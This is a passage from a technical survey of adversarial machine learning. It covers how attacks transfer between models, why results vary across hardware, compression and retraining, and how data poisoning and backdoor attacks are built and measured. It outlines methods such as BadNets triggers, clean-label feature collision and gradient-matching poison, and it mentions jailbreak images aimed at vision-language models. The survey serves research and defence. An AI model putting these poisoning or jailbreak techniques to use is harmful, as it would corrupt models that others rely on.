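The predictors of transfer were tested on images of handwritten eights and nines. The target and the surrogate each learned from 5,900 images, with no overlap, and the attacker never queried the target. Over ten repetitions with several kinds of classifier, attacks transferred better when the two models' gradients agreed more closely. Strong regularisation, which produces smoother models with smaller gradients, made a target harder to fool but made a surrogate more useful to the attacker. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data worked about as well. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, where the attacker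 could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. Gradient size is a limited predictor because it can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm. For example, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool.

The same attacks also worked on random forests, which classify using many trees of yes-or-no questions and have no gradients for an attack to follow. In one tree, a digit counted as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation computed on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, so the tree classified the digit as an eight.

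The ImageNet results are harder to fit to the formula. Liu and colleagues found that most untargeted attacks transferred between their five networks, even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. But a gradient describes only the effect of a small step, and these perturbations were large. To see the effect of larger changes, they mapped how each network classified a photograph of an anemone fish over a plane of possible changes to it. The boundaries around the correct class lined up well across the five networks. Inside that region, VGG-16 also had a small hole where only it misclassified the image. An attack that stops in the hole doesn't transfer to the other networks, which may partly explain why tiny perturbations transfer badly.

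In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models' errors overlap by counting the mutually perpendicular directions in which a picture could be changed to fool one model, and how many of these also fooled the other. If a change fools a model whenever it has at least a fraction α of the effect of an equally large change along the gradient, up to 1/α² such directions can exist, so 25 if a fifth of the effect is enough. On MNIST, with an L2 limit of 5, an average of 44.28 directions fooled one simple network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. For a pair of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and are more typical of image recognition, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24.

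They also found that the average digit reached the first model's boundary after moving 1.64 units in an adversarial direction, and that the second model's boundary was 0.32 units away from the first. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second model had gone through adversarial training. A perturbation of size 5 goes well beyond both boundaries, but it is large. It equals a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, about three times the smallest perturbations in the 2013 experiments.

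Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which two accurate models could both be fooled, but not by the same inputs. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell threes from sevens, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they changed two central pixels in every picture, giving them opposite signs in the threes and matching signs in the sevens. A linear model cannot use that pattern, but a quadratic model can use it to classify every picture correctly. After training on the new pictures, both models were still easy to fool, the linear one in the usual way and the quadratic one by flipping the two pixels' signs, but neither attack worked on the other model. Although real data may rarely contain such a clean pattern, the experiment rules out a general law that vulnerable models share their adversarial examples.

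### Fragile patterns that many models learn

The counterexample works because the two models learn different patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary models are vulnerable to the same attacks because they learn the same patterns, some of which people cannot see.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.02 in a typical photograph of a cat and −0.02 in one of a dog. A classifier trained only for accuracy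 can improve its predictions by using the texture, but an attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.03 can flip its sign. If a second model has learned the same texture, the perturbation should fool that model too.

To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained models on pictures whose labels look wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They perturbed each training picture slightly so that the classifier gave a chosen wrong class.
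3. They relabelled the picture with that wrong class, so that a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, all pictures from the same class received the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in a dog picture was paired with the wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that helps to classify ordinary photographs.

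Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the strict set, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from this set.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments from other researchers. Two commentators, Goh and Nakkiran, had been sceptical but rebuilt the mislabelling experiment and got it to work. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh explored another possible explanation, that the perturbations add a little of an ordinary, visible feature of the new class. This explained a small part of the result with random labels, but Goh found no sign of it in the strict version.

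Wallace's comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, reports that a model can also learn to classify ordinary pictures from another model's mistakes. On this view, the mislabelled pictures may pass on what the first model has learned, as any large set of its answers would. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment works between different architectures, so the second model cannot be copying weights. They said it must be learning the same features, as their own hypothesis holds. The two accounts are similar, and both predict that adversarial examples will transfer between models.

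*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) makes the most important objection for anyone who wants to reproduce an attack, which is that some adversarial examples do not transfer. Nakkiran built such examples by pushing each picture towards a wrong class for one network and, at the same time, towards the right class for ten others. The table shows how often a new network with the same architecture but fresh initial weights gave the attacker's chosen class for these pictures.

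| Attack on the first network | Success there | Success on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 limit of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The mislabelling experiment also failed with the new examples. At the L-infinity limit, a model trained on them classified 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on Nakkiran's PGD examples. So some adversarial examples exploit patterns that many models learn and others exploit quirks of one model, but both kinds fool the model they were made for almost every time. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They added that examples which neither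 transfer nor help train a new model fit the trend they had found across architectures.

Nakkiran also calls Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a fragile feature empty, because every set of data has some feature that meets it. The criticism is fair, and they accept that the definition allows combinations they did not have in mind. It matters less for their experiment, which doesn't depend on the definition. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the philosophical question of whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. We can predict transfer without answering that question if we know whether the next model will learn the features.

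The PGD rows also include the comparison missing from the 2013 tables. Changing only the initial weights, while keeping the data and architecture the same, stopped nearly half of the L-infinity examples from producing the chosen class. The success rate of 52.1% is still far higher than the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found for targeted attacks on single networks. The two results do not conflict, because Liu and colleagues used different networks, deliberately remote target classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes to CIFAR-10's ten.

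### Newer vision models and pictures given to language models

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute relations between all of them, instead of sliding small filters across it as convolutional networks do. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, with an attack limit of 16. Examples made on adversarially trained models consistently transferred better than those made on ordinary models. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already reported the same for both targeted and untargeted attacks. These results agree with what Demontis and colleagues found for strongly regularised surrogates. A developer who publishes a more robust model may therefore also be giving attackers a better surrogate.

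Researchers still measure success in different ways. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of all generated examples that the target model misclassifies. In their 2017 experiments, Tramèr and colleagues counted only pictures that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the first model afterward. Suppose an attack on 1,000 pictures that both models classify correctly fools the first model on 800 and the target model on 400 of those 800, and on no others. The success rate is 40% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

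Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text and reply in text, seemed at first to be an exception to this pattern. In 2024 two teams tried to make pictures that would get such a model to ignore its safety training. The pictures worked on the models the teams attacked but did not seem to work on others, even when one team had used eight models together to make them. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that transfer depends on where the perturbation enters the model.

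A network turns its input into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and computes its answer from that. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that give identical answers to every input but whose representations differ by a rotation. A change to the input has the same effect on both networks. Making the same change to both representations has different effects, because the same numbers represent different things in each network. If the rotation is random and the representation has H numbers, the effect on the second network is on average about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the effect on the first. For H = 4,096 that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction for the attacker.

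One study tested transfer on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Image perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that the attack had not used. Perturbations of the internal representations worked on the attacked networks but rarely on others, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the representations had perhaps diverged least. Unlike in the earlier studies, larger perturbations and larger groups of models did not improve transfer. This may be partly because the smallest perturbation limit tested, 0.25, was already larger than the usual 8/255.

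Gupta and colleagues studied vision-language models in which one network encodes the picture and a component called a projector converts the result into the language model's internal format. They argue that a picture therefore acts on the language model as a change to its representation. They found that no two of the models compared had similar representations just after the projector. When they applied the perturbation at that point instead of to the picture, it did transfer, which supports their account.

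The explanation is persuasive for these models but less general than it sounds. Gupta and colleagues treat a picture as an input for image classifiers but as part of the representation for vision-language models, although it is an input to both in the ordinary sense. Nobody could have predicted which description would fit a new design without measuring how similar the representations were. They also did not test models that process pictures and text together from the start. Their proof covers only networks that differ by a linear change of representation, and real networks differ by more.

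For language models, text attacks computed on openly available models have also worked on commercial ones, while attacks on internal representations mostly failed to transfer between independently built models. Results also varied widely when Gupta and colleagues gave vision-language models text alone. Attacks computed on two of these models worked on 14 others at rates from 0% to 100%.

### From a transfer rate to an untested model

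Liu and colleagues computed targeted attacks on four ImageNet networks and tested them on a fifth, with each of the five serving as the target in turn. The success rates ranged from 11% to 46% and averaged 32%. Each rate comes from 100 photographs, and if the 500 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 28% to 37%. That interval applies to further photographs shown to the same five networks, so a supplier can't use it to predict the success rate on an untested product.

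When predicting the rate for a sixth network, the sample size is five, because the sample is the models rather than the 500 pictures. A standard prediction interval based on the five rates runs from 0% to 77%. Even this wide interval assumes that the networks are a random sample of the models people use, and three of the five belong to the same family, ResNet. Narrowing the interval would require testing more kinds of model, since more photographs would barely change it.

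Liu and colleagues also submitted their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose training data and models they did not know. They had computed one set of 100 targeted pictures on four networks, and 38% of these produced the chosen class on ResNet-152, a network not used to compute them. Clarifai uses different labels, so they judged its results by eye. It gave a label close to the target for 18% of the pictures, and labels unrelated to the true content for 76%. The results on the surrogates were a correct indication that the service was vulnerable, but the rate on ResNet-152 was a poor estimate of how often an attacker would get the chosen result.

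A high transfer rate across varied models is therefore good evidence that a similar untested model has the same general weakness. It does not justify listing that model as an affected product, because no one has yet seen it fail. The supplier can easily check by running the stored pictures through the product. If the product classifies a picture correctly when unaltered but wrongly when altered, that error is a finding about the product that others can reproduce. If none of the altered pictures fools the product, it may still be vulnerable to an attack made specifically for it, as model B was even though it resisted the attack on A.

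## Does the flaw survive when the same model is retrained or updated?

If the supplier of the road-sign classifier runs the stored photograph through version 1.0 and gets "speed limit", that confirms the report, and an administrator will next want a list of affected versions. The TensorFlow overflow affected every release before 2.11.1, because the faulty lines stayed the same until someone edited them. Nobody edits a classifier's weights that way. The supplier may run version 1.0 on several kinds of chip, compress it for cheaper cars, retrain it on the same photographs, and later replace it with a model that has new training data and a new architecture. Each step changes the model's calculations, some far more than others.

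### The same weights on another machine

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use a sum of three numbers to explain why identical weights can give different answers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap.

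A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces in a way that depends on the chip and on the batch size (the number of inputs it processes together). In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used two Nvidia GPUs to compute a sum whose true value is 1. One returned 0.99999994 and the other 0.99999905.

Such differences matter most when a model writes text, because each word depends on the words before it. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with fixed weights, always choosing the most probable next word, on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a mathematics contest, the accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations in bfloat16, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In one of their examples, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. A tiny rounding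 difference can reverse the order of two such words and so change the rest of the answer. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that two programs for running the same language model can reach the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that hosted language models give varying answers even with random sampling switched off, mainly because the batch size changes with how many people are using the service. Users cannot control this. In the post's test, one prompt submitted 1,000 times produced 80 different replies, but only one reply when the model ran with slower calculations that do not depend on the batch. Someone who replays a jailbreak may therefore see it fail even though the provider has changed nothing. *BlockLock* (2026) reports 52.59% agreement between generated texts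 under ordinary batching and 100% with a fixed batch shape.

A classifier gives a single answer, so errors have less chance to build up. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (*Same Text, Different Prediction*, 2026) trained 180 text classifiers and varied how they ran them, keeping the weights and text fixed. At full 32-bit precision, changing only the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bfloat16, the same change shifted a prediction's probability by up to 56.7 percentage points, though labels changed mainly where the two leading classes were almost tied.

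Kasa and colleagues also prove that the label cannot change if m > 2 · TV, where m is the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes and TV is half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives the stickered stop sign 52% for "speed limit" and 48% for "stop", so m is 0.04. If running the classifier on another machine shifts one percentage point from the first class to the second, TV is 0.01 and the label stays the same. If it shifts three points, "stop" has 51% and "speed limit" 49%, so the adversarial example no longer works.

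An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation produces fragile examples, because they lie just past the boundary between two classes and rounding can push them back across it. PGD uses the whole permitted perturbation to raise the loss, so its examples often lie further from the boundary and should fool the model more reliably when replayed.

A large margin does not protect a label when the software changes the input. Programs that process several texts together add blank padding to the shorter ones. In some of Kasa and colleagues' classifiers, extra padding on the left shifted the position number of every real word. Changing the amount of padding altered about a fifth of the labels in the two affected families of classifier, including some with large margins. Numbering only the real words, in both training and use, removed the problem.

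An attacker can also exploit rounding. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues altered image classifiers so that one chosen, ordinary picture got different labels on different GPUs. They moved the class boundary right next to the picture, then reordered or slightly changed the weights until the two GPUs disagreed. This worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of GPU setups except one, which computed identical results on one of the networks. Möller, Pirch and colleagues had earlier built inputs that get conflicting predictions from different mathematical libraries, without changing the model (*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, 2025). In both cases, a report that names only the weights file is incomplete, because the error appears on one system and not on another.

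### Compressed copies

Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits, to run it on a cheaper chip. Moving Kasa and colleagues' classifiers from a full-precision GPU to an 8-bit processor changed about 0.3% of labels for the most stable kind of classifier and 5.6% for the least stable. In the worst single model, it changed 39%. One form of 8-bit arithmetic sets its scale from the largest values in the whole batch, so other people's inputs can affect a prediction. In batches of 256, swapping the other inputs changed about 3.7% of labels for the least stable kind.

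These figures are for ordinary text. Studies of adversarial images disagree about whether compression helps. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that, at medium perturbation sizes, networks compressed to 2 or 4 bits resisted PGD better than the full-precision originals. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that examples computed on a surrogate worked about equally well on 8-bit and full-precision models, but it also describes its attack as less effective at full precision, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Coarse rounding can also obscure the gradients that attacks such as PGD use, so some of the apparent protection may only reflect a weaker attack. A supplier should test the compressed copy separately before listing it as affected or safe.

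### Training again on the same data

Retraining normally starts from new random weights, reshuffles the data, and flips or crops pictures at random. Even if a developer fixes all of these with a seed, the results can still differ because some GPU libraries add numbers in a varying order to save time.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied these sources one at a time, training 100 copies of a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 for each source. The networks were about 90% accurate.

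| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test pictures on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random flips and crops | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of additions in the GPU library | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

The rows are almost identical because training magnifies even tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen trained two networks that differed only in one initial weight, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, one network was 41.27% accurate and the other 30.85%. Both finished at about 90%, but repeating the experiment with other weights produced nearly as much variation between models as all the other sources combined. They saw this instability only in networks with more than one layer. A linear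 spam filter trained properly on the same messages should end up with nearly the same weights each time.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in other behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. In one of their examples, cases early in an epidemic grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. Early data fit both pairs of values equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 5%.

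D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers by training 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the networks on corrupted pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
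| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On pixelated pictures, the networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of which networks would stay accurate on corrupted ones, so a supplier who picks the most accurate of several training runs is choosing almost at random with respect to robustness. The performance of ten networks for detecting eye disease in retina photographs also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

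These corruptions don't come from an attacker, but D'Amour and colleagues also analysed an adversarial case mathematically. They took simple networks with random first layers and chose a small shift in the inputs to harm one of them. The shift tripled that network's error but barely affected another network that had the same error on unshifted inputs. Deep networks trained on the same photographs share more vulnerabilities than these simple networks do. In Nakkiran's test, described earlier, about half of the targeted examples still worked on a network with fresh initial weights.

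Guarantees can also vary with the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and tried to prove, for 100 digits each, that no perturbation up to a fixed size could change the answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, while the share of digits with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of that spread may reflect how hard the proofs were, because the program had a five-minute limit per digit, and a missing proof does not show that an adversarial example exists. Still, a proof for version 1.0 does not carry over to a retrained version 1.1.

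### Fine-tuning and replacement

Suppliers usually update a model to improve it, whether they fine-tune it (train it further from its existing weights) or replace it with a new one. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more robust replacement protects every input that the old model protected. They ran a 50-step attack on each of seven defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, using 2,000 test pictures and the usual eight-level limit. They counted the pictures on which the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one.

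Even when the new model was more robust overall, 2% to 6% of pictures became newly vulnerable. In one replacement, the share of pictures on which the attack could cause an error fell from 41.55% to 40.65%.

| | Attack fails on the new model | Attack succeeds on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack failed on the old model | 1,043 pictures | 126 pictures |
| Attack succeeded on the old model | 144 pictures | 687 pictures |

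Of the 270 pictures that changed status, 144 stopped being vulnerable and 126 became vulnerable, a net improvement of 18. If the two models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence of any general improvement. Another replacement improved robustness more, reducing the share of vulnerable pictures from 44.15% to 36.70%, but 65 of the 2,000 pictures still became vulnerable.

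Two details limit what we can conclude from these counts. Some of the "newly vulnerable" pictures may have been vulnerable all along, since a 50-step attack can miss adversarial examples. The seven models also came from different research groups, so they may differ more than successive releases of one product do.

Angioni and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by fine-tuning the new model with a penalty for errors on perturbed pictures that the old model had classified correctly. Over ten updates, this cut the share of newly vulnerable pictures by only 0.18 points on average. An older method preserves the old model's correct answers only on unaltered pictures. In one update, it reduced ordinary errors from 12.89% to 5.35%, which a supplier who measured only ordinary accuracy would have considered a clear improvement, but errors under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%.

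Fine-tuning can also make text classifiers easier to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compares models fine-tuned only on a target task with models fine-tuned on another task first. The extra fine-tuning raised one attack's success rate by an average of 29% in relative terms, with little change in accuracy. In one case, the rate rose from 24.8% to 37.4%.

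### Three meanings of "fixed"

After any of these updates, a supplier might announce that the reported flaw is fixed. The word could refer to three different results.

| What "fixed" means | How to check it | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The reported input is handled | Run the stored picture on the new model | A slightly different perturbation of the same picture works |
| The attack method fails | Run the method again, with the same settings, against the new weights | Another method, or more steps, works |
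| The success rate has fallen | Run the strongest known attacks on a large set of inputs | Many inputs are still vulnerable, and some are newly so |

None of these guarantees the others. The success rate fell in the replacement with 270 changes, but a customer who had reported one of the 687 pictures in the bottom right cell would have seen no benefit. An attack method can also fail while the model remains just as vulnerable, as ordinary PGD did against k-Winners-Take-All.

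The obvious repair is to add the reported picture to the training data with its correct label. At best, this fixes only that picture. The network can learn a narrow exception, such as "these stickers, in these positions, in this photograph, mean stop", and an attacker can then move the stickers and run the search again on the new weights. Even the reported picture must be tested again, because training reduces the total loss over all the data and does not guarantee a correct answer on each example. The next retraining may also undo the fix. By contrast, a correct repair to the TensorFlow function stops every set of incompatible gradients, including unreported ones.

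Adversarial training goes further than retraining on a fixed list of reported examples because it keeps computing new perturbations against the current weights. This can lower the attack success rate for images that no one has reported, but the RobustBench results show that it does not bring the rate close to zero.

A list of affected versions can therefore have gaps. The stored photograph might fool version 1.0, fail against 1.1 because that version was trained with a different random seed, and work again on 1.2, even though nobody fixed or reintroduced anything. The supplier has to run the photograph on each version to find out which ones it fools. Its failure on version 1.1 doesn't show whether a new attack would work on that version.

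### Models that change without notice

People can test each version only if they know which versions exist. Providers of hosted language models can change them in ways that users do not see. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several such changes: fine-tuning, quantisation, further reinforcement learning, new hidden instructions, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

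*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an attempt to measure how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single word fragment and its probability from 189 services run by 10 providers. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the model or the way it runs has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

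A model can also become more or less robust between announced releases. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved for some categories of harm and worsened for others, and recommends testing each version instead of relying on results for an earlier one. Someone who reports a jailbreak in a hosted model can record the date, the prompt and the reply, but usually cannot tell which weights produced the reply. Only the provider can look up which version was running on that date and, if it has kept the old weights, run the prompt on other versions.

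## What must be stated to describe a poisoning attack, and does it work in a second training run?

An attacker computes an adversarial example for a model that already exists, and retraining the model may stop the example from working. In a poisoning attack, the attacker prepares data before someone else trains a model on them, and the attack succeeds only if that training run produces the fault the attacker wanted. A report of a poisoning attack is therefore partly a prediction about future training runs, and checking that prediction requires training a model, preferably more than one.

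### Three aims

Some attackers want to make a model worse in general, for example by putting so many false labels in a spam filter's training data that the filter blocks ordinary mail and people switch it off. The natural measure of such an attack is the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs, which developers will probably notice because they measure that accuracy anyway.

A targeted attack changes the output for one chosen input, such as a particular suitcase that the attacker wants a luggage scanner to pass as safe. The attacker doesn't have to alter the suitcase, and accuracy on other inputs hardly changes. A single model either makes the intended mistake on that input or doesn't, so measuring a success rate requires many targets, many training runs or both.

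A backdoor affects every input that contains the trigger. Its description needs at least two rates: how often the model gives the attacker's output when the trigger is present, and how often it behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Some researchers also test strings that resemble the trigger, because a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger is harder to find by accident.

The attacker may or may not control the labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned items have labels that a human reviewer would accept.

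### An optimisation inside another

All three aims lead to the same kind of mathematical problem. Let C be the clean data, P the poison, and w(C, P) the weights that training produces from both. The attacker's problem is to

minimise A(w(C, P)) over all permitted P,

where w(C, P) is the w that minimises L(C ∪ P, w).

L is the ordinary training objective, and A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, A is the model's loss on the target paired with the wrong label. The attacker chooses the data but not the weights, which the victim finds by solving the inner problem through training, without knowing about the outer one.

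For a very simple classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Suppose a program sorts numbers into a lower and an upper class by putting a threshold midway between the two class means. The means are 0 and 10, so the threshold is 5 and a target at 5.3 counts as upper. The attacker wants it to count as lower and may add one point, no higher than 100, with the label "lower". If the lower class has n clean points, a poison point at p moves its mean to p/(n + 1) and the threshold to

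5 + p / (2(n + 1)).

The best choice is p = 100. With 99 clean points in the lower class, this moves the threshold to 5.5 and flips the target. With 999 clean points, the threshold moves only to 5.05 and the target stays in the upper class, so the attacker would need seven points at 100. In this example, the poison has to make up slightly more than 0.6% of the lower class, however large the class is. But if a filter rejects every value above 20, flipping the target against 99 clean points takes four poison points instead of one.

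Anyone who trains this classifier again on the same data gets the same threshold, because an average does not depend on a random seed. Deep networks have no such formula for their weights. An attacker choosing how to change one pixel of a poison image needs to know how that change would affect the final weights, which depend on every step of training. Computing the exact gradient means working backwards through the whole training run, which is impractical for a large network. The inner problem also has many solutions that are almost equally good, and the victim's seed helps determine which one training reaches.

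Attackers therefore use approximations. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes an attack that calculates the poison's effect only a few training steps ahead and averages the result over many partly trained networks. It worked on deep networks trained from scratch, but it required a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that one such attack takes nearly 9,000 passes through the training data.

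### Early attacks on image classifiers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied attacks by an outsider paid to train a customer's network. The trainer copies some MNIST digits, adds a bright pixel or a small pattern to the corner of each copy, gives the copies a wrong label and adds them to the training data. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a digit with a wrong label. With the single pixel, the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of digits with the pixel. The attack still worked when the poisoned copies made up only 10% of the training set.

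Gu and colleagues also poisoned a network that detects American road signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. When they stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified the photographed sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

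These percentages come from testing one network on many pictures, since Gu and colleagues trained only one road-sign network for each trigger and type of attack. For some of the digit attacks, they had to adjust the step size or batch size to make training converge. Their attacker is allowed to do that and can hand over the finished weights. The results are good evidence that a malicious trainer can deliver a backdoored network, but weak evidence of what happens when an honest developer trains on the same data with different settings.

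Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, gave the attacker less control. Their attack starts with an ordinary picture b, say of a dog, and a target t, say a fish, and looks for a picture x that minimises

‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where g is the network's internal representation just before its last layer and β sets how closely x must resemble the dog. The result looks like a dog to a person, who labels it accordingly, but its representation is almost the same as the fish's. Retraining moves the class boundary so that the poison image counts as a dog, and the fish next to it usually ends up on the same side.

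When the victim retrained only the last layer, Shafahi and colleagues needed just one poison image per target. They attacked 1,099 different targets, starting the last layer from random weights each time, and every attack succeeded. But this layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. When all layers of a different network were retrained, a single poison image failed because the early layers moved its representation back among those of its labelled class. Fifty poison images, each with a faint overlay of the target, succeeded in about 60% of 30 trials for one pair of classes (95% confidence interval about 42% to 75%).

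### The same poison in eight training runs

Geiping and colleagues tested poison on networks trained from scratch. An attacker with no limits could simply insert the target with the wrong label, and its gradient would push the weights toward the wrong answer throughout training. Their attack imitates this gradient with correctly labelled pictures:

1. Take an ordinary trained network and compute the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce.
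2. Perturb the poison pictures, within a limit, until their combined gradient points as nearly as possible in the same direction.
3. Repeat from several random starts and keep the best set.

They drew ten cases at random, each with its own target and poison pictures, and trained eight new networks on each poisoned CIFAR-10 set. The attacker could alter 1% of the pictures by up to 16 brightness levels. The table shows how often the networks assigned the target the class the attacker wanted.

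| Victim flips and crops pictures at random | Attacker allows for this | Average success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 0 points |
| Yes | No | 32.5% | 12.3 points |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% | 6.1 points |

One routine setting in the victim's training recipe cut the success rate by two-thirds. The standard error in the middle row implies that the success rates of the ten poisoned sets had a standard deviation of about 39 points. If every set had been equally likely to work in every run, eight runs per set would have produced a standard deviation of only about 17 points. So some sets probably worked in most runs and others in hardly any. The average over these ten sets is therefore a poor guide to how often another poisoned dataset will work, which is better measured by training on that dataset repeatedly.

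Geiping and colleagues also uploaded one poisoned ImageNet set to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models on customers' data by an undisclosed method, and trained on it five times. The attacker's label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs, but the top answer in only one. The data, the service and the chosen settings were the same each time, so the poison did not reliably work in a second run. The rate of one in five is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 72%.

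### A common benchmark

By 2020 many poisoning attacks had high published success rates, but researchers had tested them under different conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time, usually with 100 trials. The table covers two of the four attacks, feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues' method) and convex polytope, which surrounds the target's representation with those of several poison pictures.

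| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly as first published | 92% | 88% |
| Usual optimiser, random flips and crops | 51% | 12% |
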